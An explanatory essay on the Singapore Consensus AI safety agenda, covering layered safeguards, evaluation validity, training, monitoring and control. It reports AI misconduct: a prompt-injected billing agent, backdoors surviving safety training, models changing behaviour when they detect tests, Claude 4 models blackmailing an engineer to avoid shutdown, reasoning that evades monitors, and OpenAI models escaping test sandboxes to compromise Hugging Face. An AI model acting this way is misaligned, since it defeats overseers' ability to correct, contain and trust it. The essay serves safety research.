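# The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research: layered safeguards, three research areas and shared interests

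## What the Singapore Consensus is and how its layers are meant to work

The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is an international research agenda for making AI trustworthy, reliable and secure, developed through conferences that Singapore convened. The first edition (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) appeared on 8 May 2025, and an update (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) followed in July 2026. The 2025 edition sorts safety research into three areas. Risk assessment covers how to measure the severity and likelihood of a harm. Development covers how to specify, build and verify a trustworthy system. Control covers how to monitor a system once it exists and intervene when needed. The 2026 edition adds a fourth area, societal resilience, which covers preparing society to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse.

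A planning committee of eight researchers wrote the consultation draft: Dawn Song and Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, Lan Xue and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, Yoshua Bengio and Tegan Maharaj of the Montreal institute Mila, Luke Ong of Nanyang Technological University, and Max Tegmark of MIT. They built on the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Bengio and backed by 33 governments, and on earlier agendas from companies, government bodies and academics. The committee sent the draft to all participants in the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI) on 26 April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries, and revised it over several rounds of comments. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, academics from China and the United States, and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean government AI institutes. All of them took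 part as individuals, so their contributions do not commit their employers to anything. The 2026 edition was developed in much the same way, around a meeting in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries.

Both editions cover technical research and leave out research on AI policy. They focus mainly on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks or that developers can adapt to do them. General-purpose AI includes chatbots but not self-driving cars. Both editions use "model" to mean a program, usually learned from data, that turns inputs into outputs. A system combines one or more models with the other parts of a working product, such as a user interface or a content filter. An agent plans and acts over many steps with little human oversight, for example by creating files or using websites. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and modify.

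The consensus is limited to broad agreement among contributors on which research is worth doing. Neither edition ranks the items. Bengio and colleagues call some priorities critical, but they write in their conclusion that contributors disagree about how to prioritise among them. The organisers' web page, SCAI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, describes the aim as "substantial consensus" and calls the agenda a living document. The agenda binds no government or company. According to MDDI's *Summary of the Asia Tech x Singapore Government-to-Government Roundtable on Digital Trust*, a note from Singapore's digital ministry, officials at one intergovernmental meeting acknowledged it as important for future discussions, but that acknowledgement is not a promise to fund or adopt anything.

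### Several safeguards instead of one

Both editions rely on defence-in-depth, the practice of using several safeguards so that if one fails, another still prevents the harm. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the background to this idea. Nuclear power is the standard example. Operators try to keep a plant running without faults, install surveillance systems to catch the faults that occur anyway, and prepare emergency responses in case a fault gets past those systems. The psychologist James Reason illustrated the same idea with the Swiss cheese model, in which each protection is a slice of cheese and the holes are conditions in which it fails. An accident normally happens only when the holes in every slice line up.

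Much of the earlier work on AI safety looked for one technique that would solve the whole problem of making AI do what people intend. Dung and Mai call this the unitary model, and they reject it because no known technique is dependable enough on its own against catastrophic harm. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues tested language models with a backdoor, meaning that a particular trigger in the prompt set off undesirable behaviour. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor, even when the researchers combined three kinds of it. This is a good reason to distrust any single technique, but also a warning about layers, because three of them together failed to reliably remove the same backdoor. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both now use the idea of defence-in-depth to describe their own safety work.

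Song and colleagues apply the idea to each stage of a system's life. Risk assessment informs decisions about what to build and whether to release it. Development work aims to make the system behave well by design. Once people are using the system, control is meant to catch bad behaviour that the design did not prevent.

Risk assessment doesn't fit well into the picture of layered safeguards, because measuring a danger doesn't prevent it. An inspector who finds a cracked pipe in a power plant prevents an accident only if someone then repairs the pipe or shuts down the plant. Likewise, an AI risk assessment has its effect through the other two areas, when a measured risk crosses some threshold and developers change the system or add controls. Song and colleagues come close to saying this in the caption to their diagram of the three areas, where design and control make a system behave as desired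 and assessment checks whether it does.

The framework offers less protection if a single missed risk can weaken both development and control. Suppose evaluators fail to notice that a model can help with a new kind of cyberattack. Developers will not train the model to refuse such requests, and the people who write its monitoring rules will not cover them either.

Development and control also overlap. Song and colleagues, who draw the areas as a Venn diagram, illustrate this overlap with an external filter that blocks questions about bioweapons. If the system is just the large language model (the kind of model behind chatbots), the filter intervenes from outside, which is control. If the system includes the filter, adding it is part of building the system, which is development.

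The printed caption obscures this because its area numbers are almost certainly one too low. It puts the filter in Area 2 when the language model is the system and in Area 1 when the filter is part of the system. The 2025 edition numbers assessment 1, development 2 and control 3, so the caption, read literally, classes building a filter into a product as risk assessment. The sentence just before the caption presents the filter as an example of the overlap between Areas 2 and 3.

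Even with the numbers corrected, the classification is still imprecise. The glossary of the 2025 edition includes content filters among the parts of a system, which suggests they belong under development, while the chapter on control treats a classifier that screens a chatbot's answers as a form of monitoring. Finding out how many layers protect a product therefore requires counting its safeguards rather than relying on the chapter headings.

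### A hijacked agent

An AI agent that pays a company's bills might read an email in which an attacker has hidden instructions to log in to the company's online customer database and export every record to an outside address. Security researchers call this prompt injection.

Safe design offers one chance to stop the attack. Developers can train a model on hostile inputs until it mostly ignores them, which Song and colleagues list under robustness. If the agent obeys anyway, a separate program called a runtime monitor checks what it is about to do. The monitor may catch the attack because exporting customer records has nothing to do with paying bills. If the monitor also fails, the database can require the agent to identify itself.

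Identification alone does not stop a hijacked agent, because the agent still carries its genuine credentials. Proof of identity by itself mostly helps investigators trace what happened, which is the purpose Bengio and colleagues give for it. To block the export, the credential must also specify what the agent may do, and the database must reject everything else. The example assumes that both conditions hold.

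Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that three safeguards each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, meaning that an attack that gets past one safeguard is no more likely to get past the others, then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks get past all three. If the misses overlap completely, the same 10% of attacks get past every safeguard, and two of the three add no protection.

Reality probably lies somewhere between these two cases. Suppose that 2% of attacks defeat all three safeguards and that the other misses are independent. Each safeguard still misses 10% of attacks overall, so it misses 8 of every 98 remaining attacks, or about 8.2%. All three therefore miss another 0.98 × (8/98)³, or about 0.05%, of all attacks. Adding the 2% gives about 2.05%, roughly twenty times the figure for full independence.

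| Illustrative assumption | Attacks that get through |
|---|---|
| Three safeguards, each missing 10%, independent misses | 0.1% |
| Three safeguards, each missing 10%, misses coincide perfectly | 10% |
| Three safeguards, each missing 10%, 2% of attacks defeat all | about 2.05% |
| The same with a fourth safeguard that has the same weakness | about 2.00% |
| Three safeguards, each missing only 5%, 2% of attacks defeat all | about 2.00% |
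| Three safeguards, each missing 10%, 1% of attacks defeat all | about 1.07% |

Once the safeguards share a failure, it accounts for most of the total failure rate. Adding a fourth safeguard or halving every safeguard's miss rate then barely lowers the total, but halving the rate of the shared failure cuts it nearly in half.

One attack that would belong to the 2% is an attacker sending a convincing invoice with the wrong account number. The invoice contains no hidden instruction for the agent to resist, the payment looks normal to the monitor because the agent's job is to pay bills, and the agent's credential permits the payment.

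### Which techniques fail together

In October 2025, Dung and Mai tried to work out how many failures the leading safety techniques have in common. They show why this matters with an example of ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures were independent, all ten safeguards would fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures were perfectly correlated, all ten would fail together one time in ten, which is worse than a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred.

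They ran no experiments. They chose seven alignment techniques, meaning methods for making AI behave as intended, and seven conditions that might defeat many techniques at once. For each pairing they then argued, largely from published research, whether the condition would leave the technique with a non-negligible chance of failing. The conditions were these:

- Cost: developers will not or cannot pay for the technique, usually because it makes the system perform worse.
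- Capability: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves in sudden jumps.
- Deception: models learn early in their development to pretend to share human goals.
- Collusion: AI systems work together against the people overseeing them.
- Emergent misalignment: narrow training, for example on writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave across many subjects.
- Hard checking: judging a piece of work is not much easier than doing it.
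- Bad generalisation: a model behaves well in training and dangerously elsewhere.

| Technique | How it works | Conditions that defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training steers it towards the answers they prefer | All except cost and collusion |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | An AI does the rating, following principles that people wrote | All except cost |
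| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A less capable supervisor trains a more capable model | All except cost |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | All except deception; cost unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty | Deception, bad generalisation |
| Scientist AI | A system without goals of its own explains observations and answers questions | Cost; capability and collusion unclear |
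| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, and the combined skill trains a stronger one | Cost, bad generalisation |

The techniques that require the least extra labour and lose the least performance have the most weaknesses in common. Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation share five of the seven failure conditions. Dung and Mai attribute this to the fact that all three adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a large body of data, and all three assume that checking work is easier than doing it. Scientist AI and iterated amplification have fewer weaknesses, but they sacrifice so much performance or require so much human labour that competing companies are unlikely to adopt them. The most interesting combination is debate with representation engineering, because debate can expose a deceptive model and representation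 engineering withstands most of the conditions that defeat debate. Both are still vulnerable to bad generalisation, as is every technique on the list except Scientist AI, and it is not yet known whether debate works in practice.

Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many techniques share many failures, and they call their analysis exploratory. Some of their verdicts differ between the text and the summary table. The text describes iterated amplification as possibly prone to deception and collusion, while the table lists neither as a problem. The text also counts extreme capability as a failure condition for Scientist AI, while the table marks this "unclear". A bigger limitation is that the analysis identifies shared failure conditions without measuring how correlated the failures are. Two techniques can both have a non-negligible chance of failing against deceptive models even if one fails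 rarely and the other nearly always. The tally counts both the same way, so it can't be used to calculate a figure like the 2% in the hijacking example.

Dung and Mai considered only techniques that make a model safe mainly through training and design. They set aside monitoring, safety evaluations and governance controls, which they call promising parts of defence-in-depth because they work so differently. A monitor can halt a suspicious export however the agent was trained. Defenders of the Singapore framework can therefore reply that overlap among training methods is weak evidence of overlap between development and control.

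The reply is only partly convincing. Song and colleagues classify debate, weak-to-strong generalisation and Scientist AI as control techniques, so some of the techniques in the analysis also belong to the control side of the framework. Many monitors are also AI models, and one trained on the same data as the agent may miss the same attacks. Safeguards that don't rely on a model's judgement, such as a database that refuses any request outside an agent's permissions, are more plausibly independent, though the false invoice would get past that check too.

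## Risk assessment and the development of trustworthy systems

Risk assessors first identify a hazard, such as a chatbot that could help criminals break into computer networks. They then measure the model's capability, meaning whether it can give that help, and its propensity, meaning how readily it does so. They compare the results with a risk threshold, a level of measured risk or capability at which the developer is supposed to take a set action, such as adding safeguards or delaying the release.

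Developers often define thresholds by things they can measure, such as test scores. For example, Song and colleagues say a developer might treat a system as an unacceptable risk if it can substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks. Deciding what score amounts to substantial help is hard, and Bengio and colleagues list practical thresholds among the open research problems. A threshold also constrains a company only while the company keeps it in place. Bengio and colleagues note that some AI companies have revised their safety frameworks when models crossed earlier thresholds.

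Several developers now report that their tests can't rule out a high risk of biological misuse, but this doesn't show that the risk is high. Uplift studies can reduce the uncertainty. Researchers give the same task to people with access to the AI and people without it, then compare how well they do. For example, if 30% of people with the AI and 20% of those without it completed the task, the uplift would be 10 percentage points. The comparison group is needed because some people would complete the task without the AI. The result also depends on who takes part, since a model may help a novice a lot but an expert very little.

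### Whether a test measures the right thing

Song and colleagues distinguish three kinds of validity that a test needs. One is internal validity, which means the score reflects a real ability and not a quirk of test-taking. For instance, a model that has learned to pick the longest option in a multiple-choice exam can score well without knowing the subject.

External validity means that a test result carries over to real use. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, looked at a popular programming test that scores AI-written code automatically. It reported in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) that the software's maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed.

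A test has construct validity if it measures the abstract concept it is meant to measure. A deception test that counts every false statement lacks construct validity because it treats honest mistakes as lies.

The 2025 edition has a separate heading for metrology, the science of measurement. Under it, Song and colleagues argue that more precise measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins. The 2026 edition drops the heading but still covers flaws in tests under system evaluations. The change is a little surprising, because measurement has become harder since 2025.

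METR, for example, measures a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original results. At that pace, a model could cross a threshold set at twice today's time horizon in about four months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and found that the abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but getting harder to measure.

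Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. A threshold based only on automatically checkable tasks would therefore be a poor measure of whether AI can take over research, which also involves choosing what to study.

### Audits by outsiders

Outside auditors can check a developer's results, but the developer doesn't want anyone to copy the model's parameters, and the auditor doesn't want the developer to prepare the model for the test. The ideal in both editions is a double-blind audit, in which the auditor can't directly access the parameters and the developer can't see which tests the auditor runs. Song and colleagues write that suitable methods are known to be possible. Researchers still need to work out how much access each kind of test requires, and engineers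 need to build the infrastructure.

Double-blindness does not determine how much the public sees. In October 2026 METR examined how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR had a high level of access, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. Readers therefore know what METR concluded but have to trust its reading of most of the key evidence.

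### Why passing a test proves little

Even a good audit covers only some of the situations a model will encounter, so the worst behaviour testers find is a lower bound on the worst the model could do. Suppose a model behaves dangerously in one conversation out of 10,000. Testers who run 1,000 conversations have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong, since 0.9999^1000 is about 0.905. If the public has a million conversations with the model every day, it will behave dangerously in about 100 of them.

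Song and colleagues mention a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, a flaw nobody found until after the system was released. Testers can search for flaws more thoroughly by removing a model's trained refusals, giving it tools or slightly altering its parameters. Bengio and colleagues conclude that established methods still can't give high confidence about the worst case.

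Some models also recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation of Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The model often stated that it thought it was in a test, and Apollo concluded that its evaluations couldn't provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. Later models seem to be better at this. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) examined 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like a trap.

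A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick and tentative experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when a line at the start of the prompt identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose cheating rate fell from 57% to 53%.

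Tests can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose shifted the results in opposite directions. This may explain the strong effect of peralice's added sentence, which came close to revealing the purpose of the test. The findings also mean that a test can overstate how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use and still miss its worst behaviour.

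Correcting for this bias would require knowing its direction and size. Anthropic's analysis of an automated behavioural audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 flagged 43% of transcripts in which the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic published little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

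The same problem weakens safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. The developer models the risks, states its assumptions and combines the evidence. In a very simple safety case, the developer might argue that a model failed every hacking test, that the testers brought out its full ability, and that it therefore can't be much help to hackers. If the model recognised the tests and deliberately underperformed, the second premise is false and the argument fails.

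### Specify, validate, build, verify

Song and colleagues take their sequence of development steps from safety engineering. Developers specify the behaviour they want, check that it is the right behaviour to want (validation), build a system intended to show it, and check that the system does (verification).

Both editions give the example of a chatbot that learns to flatter people because its developers trained it on user approval. Such flattery can do serious harm. In April 2025, OpenAI's tests failed to detect excessive flattery in GPT-4o. Bengio and colleagues report that the model affirmed unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm.

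The fault arises during specification. The developers want helpful and accurate answers, but they make approval the target because it is easier to measure. Such answers usually win approval, but not from someone who has a bad business plan and wants to hear that it is brilliant.

The mistake is easiest to catch during validation, before developers train the model. Developers could collect questions from people who hold a false belief and see whether those people prefer a correction or an answer that agrees with them. If these people prefer agreement, approval is the wrong target. Song and colleagues propose a more general version of this check, in which researchers search a specification for loopholes.

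More effective training on approval produces a more effective flatterer, so the building step can go perfectly and still make things worse. Verification won't help either if developers only check the chatbot against the original specification, since users do approve of its answers. It can catch the fault if the specification also requires the same factual answer whatever opinion the user expresses. Testers can then ask one question several times, state a different opinion each time and compare the answers. Developers can also validate a second time, because the definition of validation in both editions covers the final system as well as the specification. They can check whether real conversations leave people better informed, as well as whether people liked them.

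Some specification problems are harder to fix. People's preferences change and sometimes contradict each other. People also disagree about how AI should behave. Both editions call this disagreement fundamentally unsolvable, although procedures such as voting can produce a result that most people accept. Someone can also misuse a system by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless, which a rule that judges one request at a time will miss.

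### The hope for formal guarantees

Testing can find faults but can't show that there are none. Formal verification, a more ambitious approach, uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets its specification under stated assumptions. The 2025 edition lists three lines of work under the heading "guaranteed safety by design". Researchers could convert some of what a model has learned into ordinary program code and prove that the code is correct. They could build verifiable models of how an AI affects its surroundings, or assemble large systems from small verified parts.

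Song and colleagues illustrate a limit of the first approach with the example of a physicist who could write a program for steering a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother. Much of what a neural network does may be like recognising a face, in which case only part of its ability could be converted into code.

Both editions acknowledge that current methods can't give strong assurances about how frontier systems behave. The 2026 edition no longer has a separate heading for work on stronger assurances and discusses it under verification, where Bengio and colleagues describe the methods as neither common nor practical for frontier AI. For now, it is more realistic to prove properties of the software around a model, such as the code that confines an agent. Even a complete proof would inherit any mistake in the specification, so a chatbot proven to maximise user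 approval would flatter its users.

### How far trained behaviour carries over

Nobody can prove that a frontier model is safe, so developers have to rely on its good behaviour in training carrying over to situations that the training didn't include. Agents make this harder, and the 2026 edition gives them their own heading in its section on development. Bengio and colleagues report that a language model is often more likely to comply with a harmful request when it runs as an agent than when it runs as a chatbot.

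Anthropic had a similar problem with its Claude 4 models, which sometimes took harmful actions in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to gaps in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats without tools. Adding descriptions of tools to the training environments substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools didn't help with the users' requests.

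They also compared several kinds of training data, mostly on the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of the AI behaving well in dilemmas much like those in the test only reduced the rate of misbehaviour from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about why the AI acted as it did, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1%.

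A different dataset worked as well with about one twenty-eighth as much text. In it, the user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives careful advice, rather than facing a dilemma itself. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training directly on imitations of the test lowered the measured rate but did not improve results on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. In the terms of the 2025 edition, the test loses its external validity when the developer trains for it.

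The results suggest that examples of good behaviour don't fully determine what a model learns from them. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They first trained models on documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then gave them identical training on examples. Models that started with different specifications could end up with different values. Writing down the reasons for a rule may therefore help build the system as well as specify it.

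### Limiting autonomy, generality or intelligence

Another approach is to build systems that lack some of the abilities that would make them dangerous. Both editions distinguish autonomy (acting independently), generality (handling many kinds of task) and intelligence (being good at a task). AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in a narrow domain but has neither autonomy nor generality. A robotic lawn mower is autonomous but neither general nor intelligent. Both systems are easy to control. Systems that combine all three are the hardest to control, so this approach removes or reduces at least one.

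A self-driving car better than any human driver would be autonomous and intelligent, but Song and colleagues consider the risk of it escaping human control negligible because it can do little besides drive. The proposal addresses loss of control and some kinds of misuse, so ordinary accidents, such as the car running someone over, need other safeguards.

| Property to limit | Approach in the 2025 edition | Approach in the 2026 edition |
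|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Train systems that have little or no agency | Sandboxing, which restricts what an agent can affect |
| Generality | Remove risky knowledge or confine a system to one domain | Machine unlearning, which suppresses abilities in high-risk domains |
| Intelligence | Limit how capable a system is within a domain | Match the capability of the system to the difficulty and danger of the task |

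The change under autonomy is the most important. A sandboxed agent can still plan and act, but only within boundaries its operators set. This suits the market better, since companies want agents that can do things, but it makes safety depend on those boundaries holding. Limiting intelligence is easier to reconcile with commercial interests, because many people use chatbots for simple questions and summaries that don't require the most capable model. Unlearning currently prevents some legitimate uses of the suppressed knowledge, and attackers can often recover that knowledge.

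### Open-weight models and filtered training data

Removed knowledge that comes back is a particular problem for open-weight models, which have their own heading in the 2026 edition. Anyone who downloads such a model can switch off external filters and retrain it, and the developer can't recall the copies. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. An ability that safeguards restrict in a closed model today may therefore soon be available without them.

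Developers could keep a model from learning dangerous material by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and others on data filtered to remove documents related to biological threats. Their simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main training stage. In the later stage, a more selective version used a second program to keep harmless documents that the list alone would have removed. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

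O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of relevant text. Bengio and colleagues summarise the result as more than ten times the resistance of methods applied after the main training. O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

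The models were fairly small, with 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests used harmless questions as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Bengio and colleagues caution that researchers don't yet know which abilities filtering works for. Filtering seems best suited to specialised facts that appear in a few documents, and less suited to something like deception, which a model could learn from many ordinary stories.

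A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone supplies, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material, helped against this. But an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information defeated every defence the researchers tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together.

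A realistic test of an open-weight model should therefore include deliberately retraining it to cause harm before release, while the developer can still withhold the model. Bengio and colleagues report that such testing is uncommon, and that it remains unclear how to estimate the worst that a determined attacker could make a model do.

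## Control after deployment, and why societal resilience became a fourth area

Control starts once a system exists. The operator observes what the system is doing, compares it with what it should be doing, intervenes if the two differ, and then checks whether the intervention worked. Engineers call this a feedback loop. A thermostat, for example, measures a room's temperature, turns on the heating if the room is too cold, and keeps measuring so that it can turn the heating off again.

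With a chatbot, the operator can observe the user's messages, the model's answers, the reasoning it writes before answering and, to some extent, its internal activity. A program might score each draft answer for danger and withhold any that scores too high. Continuing to observe after an intervention matters most for agents, because an agent that can't complete a task one way may try another. If a monitor blocks a command that would delete a customer's files, the agent may find a different command with the same effect, which an operator who stopped watching after the first block would miss.

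Song and colleagues apply control at three levels: the AI system itself, the wider ecosystem of AI systems and data, and society. Filters and off-switches work at the level of the system. An off-switch is hard to build because a system may run on many machines at once, and because something else has to take over critical tasks such as driving when the system shuts down.

Researchers also try to trace where content and models came from across the AI ecosystem. A company can put a watermark, a hidden pattern that software can detect, into the images or text that its model generates. Similar marks in a model's parameters can help researchers identify which model someone has copied or modified. People can remove these marks, but Song and colleagues compare them to fingerprints, which help forensic scientists even though criminals can avoid leaving them.

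For society, the main tool is incident response, which means detecting an accident or attack, coordinating the people who need to act, and recovering. For example, a hospital might have to disconnect a compromised AI system while keeping its emergency department open. Controls further from the AI system are slower to act. A filter can stop a dangerous answer before anyone reads it, but tracing a fake video usually begins after people have shared it.

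### Ashby's law and the limits of human overseers

The 2025 edition draws on the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set out in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. In Song and colleagues' summary of the law, safety guarantees generally require a control system at least as complex as the system it controls. Ashby's law is narrower. It relates the number of outcomes a controller can't prevent to the number of responses it has.

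In a simple example, a cold store faces eight possible disturbances, which would raise the temperature by 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 or 7 degrees. The controller can see which one has occurred, but can only do nothing or cool the room by 4 degrees. Its best policy is to do nothing about the four smallest disturbances and cool the room after the four largest. The room then ends up 0, 1, 2 or 3 degrees above the target, so four outcomes remain.

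No other policy leaves fewer than four possible temperatures, because with eight disturbances and two responses, at least one response has to deal with four or more disturbances, each of which leads to a different temperature. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes, rounded up. Keeping the cold store at exactly one temperature would take eight responses.

The calculation holds only if the same response to two different disturbances never produces the same outcome. The controller must also be able to tell the disturbances apart to reach the minimum number of outcomes. A controller that couldn't see them and always did nothing would leave all eight outcomes possible.

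These details make the law less discouraging than the 2025 edition's summary makes it sound. If the food keeps safely anywhere up to 3 degrees above the target, two responses are enough. The condition also fails for an off-switch, because the outcome is the same, no further action, whatever the agent was about to do. A very simple controller can therefore stop a very complex system. The law is a serious obstacle mainly when people want the system to keep working and behave well in many different situations.

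Song and colleagues apply the law to human overseers, whose thinking speed, expertise, attention and reliability limit what they can control even with help from AI. If an agent proposes 600 actions an hour and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to check each one, the reviewer can check only 120 an hour. The reviewer must either refuse the other 480, which makes the agent much less useful, or approve them unread.

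A reviewer who can only approve or refuse actions could in principle block every harmful one, given enough time and the ability to recognise harm. Someone who doesn't understand the code an agent has written can't tell a safe version from a sabotaged one. Speed and understanding therefore limit human overseers more than the number of responses available to them.

Bengio and colleagues dropped Ashby's law from the 2026 edition's chapter on control, and his book no longer appears in the main report's reference list. They still call human involvement essential. Little is lost by the omission, because the 2025 edition left open how to measure whether a controller has enough variety, and without that measure nobody could apply the law to a real AI system.

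### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor that reads these steps can sometimes catch a problem early, such as when a programming agent writes that it will change the tests so that its faulty code passes. The 2025 edition discusses the reliability of such reasoning mainly in the development research area, as a way to verify a system, while the 2026 edition moves the subject to control.

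A model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. In experiments that both editions cite, models gave a logical argument for an answer they had chosen because of a hint, such as the correct option always being "B", so a monitor that read only the argument would find nothing wrong.

Developers can make this worse by using a monitor's output as a training signal, which Bengio and colleagues warn can make the monitor less reliable. If training penalises a model whenever the monitor flags its reasoning, the model can reduce the penalty equally well by behaving better or by writing reasoning that the monitor doesn't flag.

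A model might cheat on 100 of 1,000 tasks, with a monitor catching 90 of those cases. If the developer trains the model against the monitor and the number of flags falls to nine, the developer can't tell from that number alone what changed. The model may now cheat on only ten tasks, with the monitor still catching 90% of them, or it may still cheat on 100 tasks, with the monitor catching only 9%.

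A choice during development can therefore disable a safeguard that the operator relies on after release. Checking a sample of tasks by hand, or keeping a separate monitor out of training, would help the developer tell the two cases apart. A separate monitor provides weaker evidence than a manual check, because reasoning that gets past one monitor may also get past a similar one.

### AI systems as overseers

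If people can't check everything a highly capable system does, other AI systems might do some of the checking. Research on scalable oversight aims to let less capable overseers supervise more capable systems. Both editions describe this as unsolved, and Bengio and colleagues caution that some proposed techniques might not work for systems far beyond human ability.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that the alignment of the overseers is unverified. A company that uses one model to check another still needs some reason to trust the checker. This is already a practical problem, because AI companies increasingly use AI for internal safety testing and oversight. They worry that staff at these companies may struggle to understand how the resulting oversight works.

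Researchers are also trying to estimate how likely a combination of control methods is to succeed. Such an estimate would be more useful than a separate success rate for each method, but it would have to account for failures the methods share.

Better oversight may not make the world safer overall. Bengio and colleagues note that developers could use the same methods to build systems beyond what people can reliably monitor. They also warn against "safetywashing", or presenting research as safety work when it has no net safety benefit. For example, an oversight method that catches twice as many errors could reduce harm, but a company might also respond by giving its agents much riskier work.

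### How OpenAI stops its own models

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of the environments meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how the models compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full ability.

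On 18 November, OpenAI set out revised safeguards, which its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides into three stages. During research, the company contains models in isolated environments. When its own staff use a model, it tests alignment and closely monitors behaviour. After public release, it adds protections against misuse and misalignment on a large scale. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company now monitors most internal and external uses, including every internal use that involves tools. OpenAI concluded from the incident that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

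OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, also called Control Room, that now lets the company stop models running on its research infrastructure. The system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if Control Room itself goes down. This is sensible because an attack or fault that disabled the system would otherwise leave the models running without an off-switch.

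The 35 seconds do not include the time needed to notice a problem and decide what to do, which will make up most of the delay in many incidents. If a monitor took two minutes to raise an alarm and an employee took ten minutes to investigate, the model could run for more than 12 minutes after its first harmful action. A fast halt is still valuable, because an agent that takes one action a second could take another 35 actions after the decision to stop it.

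### Why resilience became a separate area

The 2026 edition gives societal resilience its own area because, according to Bengio and colleagues, growing misuse and malfunctions show that preventing harm is not enough. They cite a steep rise in AI-enabled cyberattacks and sexual abuse material, including fake nude images of real people. They also describe cases in which chatbots supported the harmful beliefs and plans of psychologically vulnerable people.

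Open-weight models are another reason. In September 2025, Anthropic detected and blocked an attempt to automate cyberattacks with Claude. It could do this because the attackers were using Claude on a service it controlled. If they had run a downloaded open-weight model on their own computers, its developer could not have monitored their conversations or closed their accounts.

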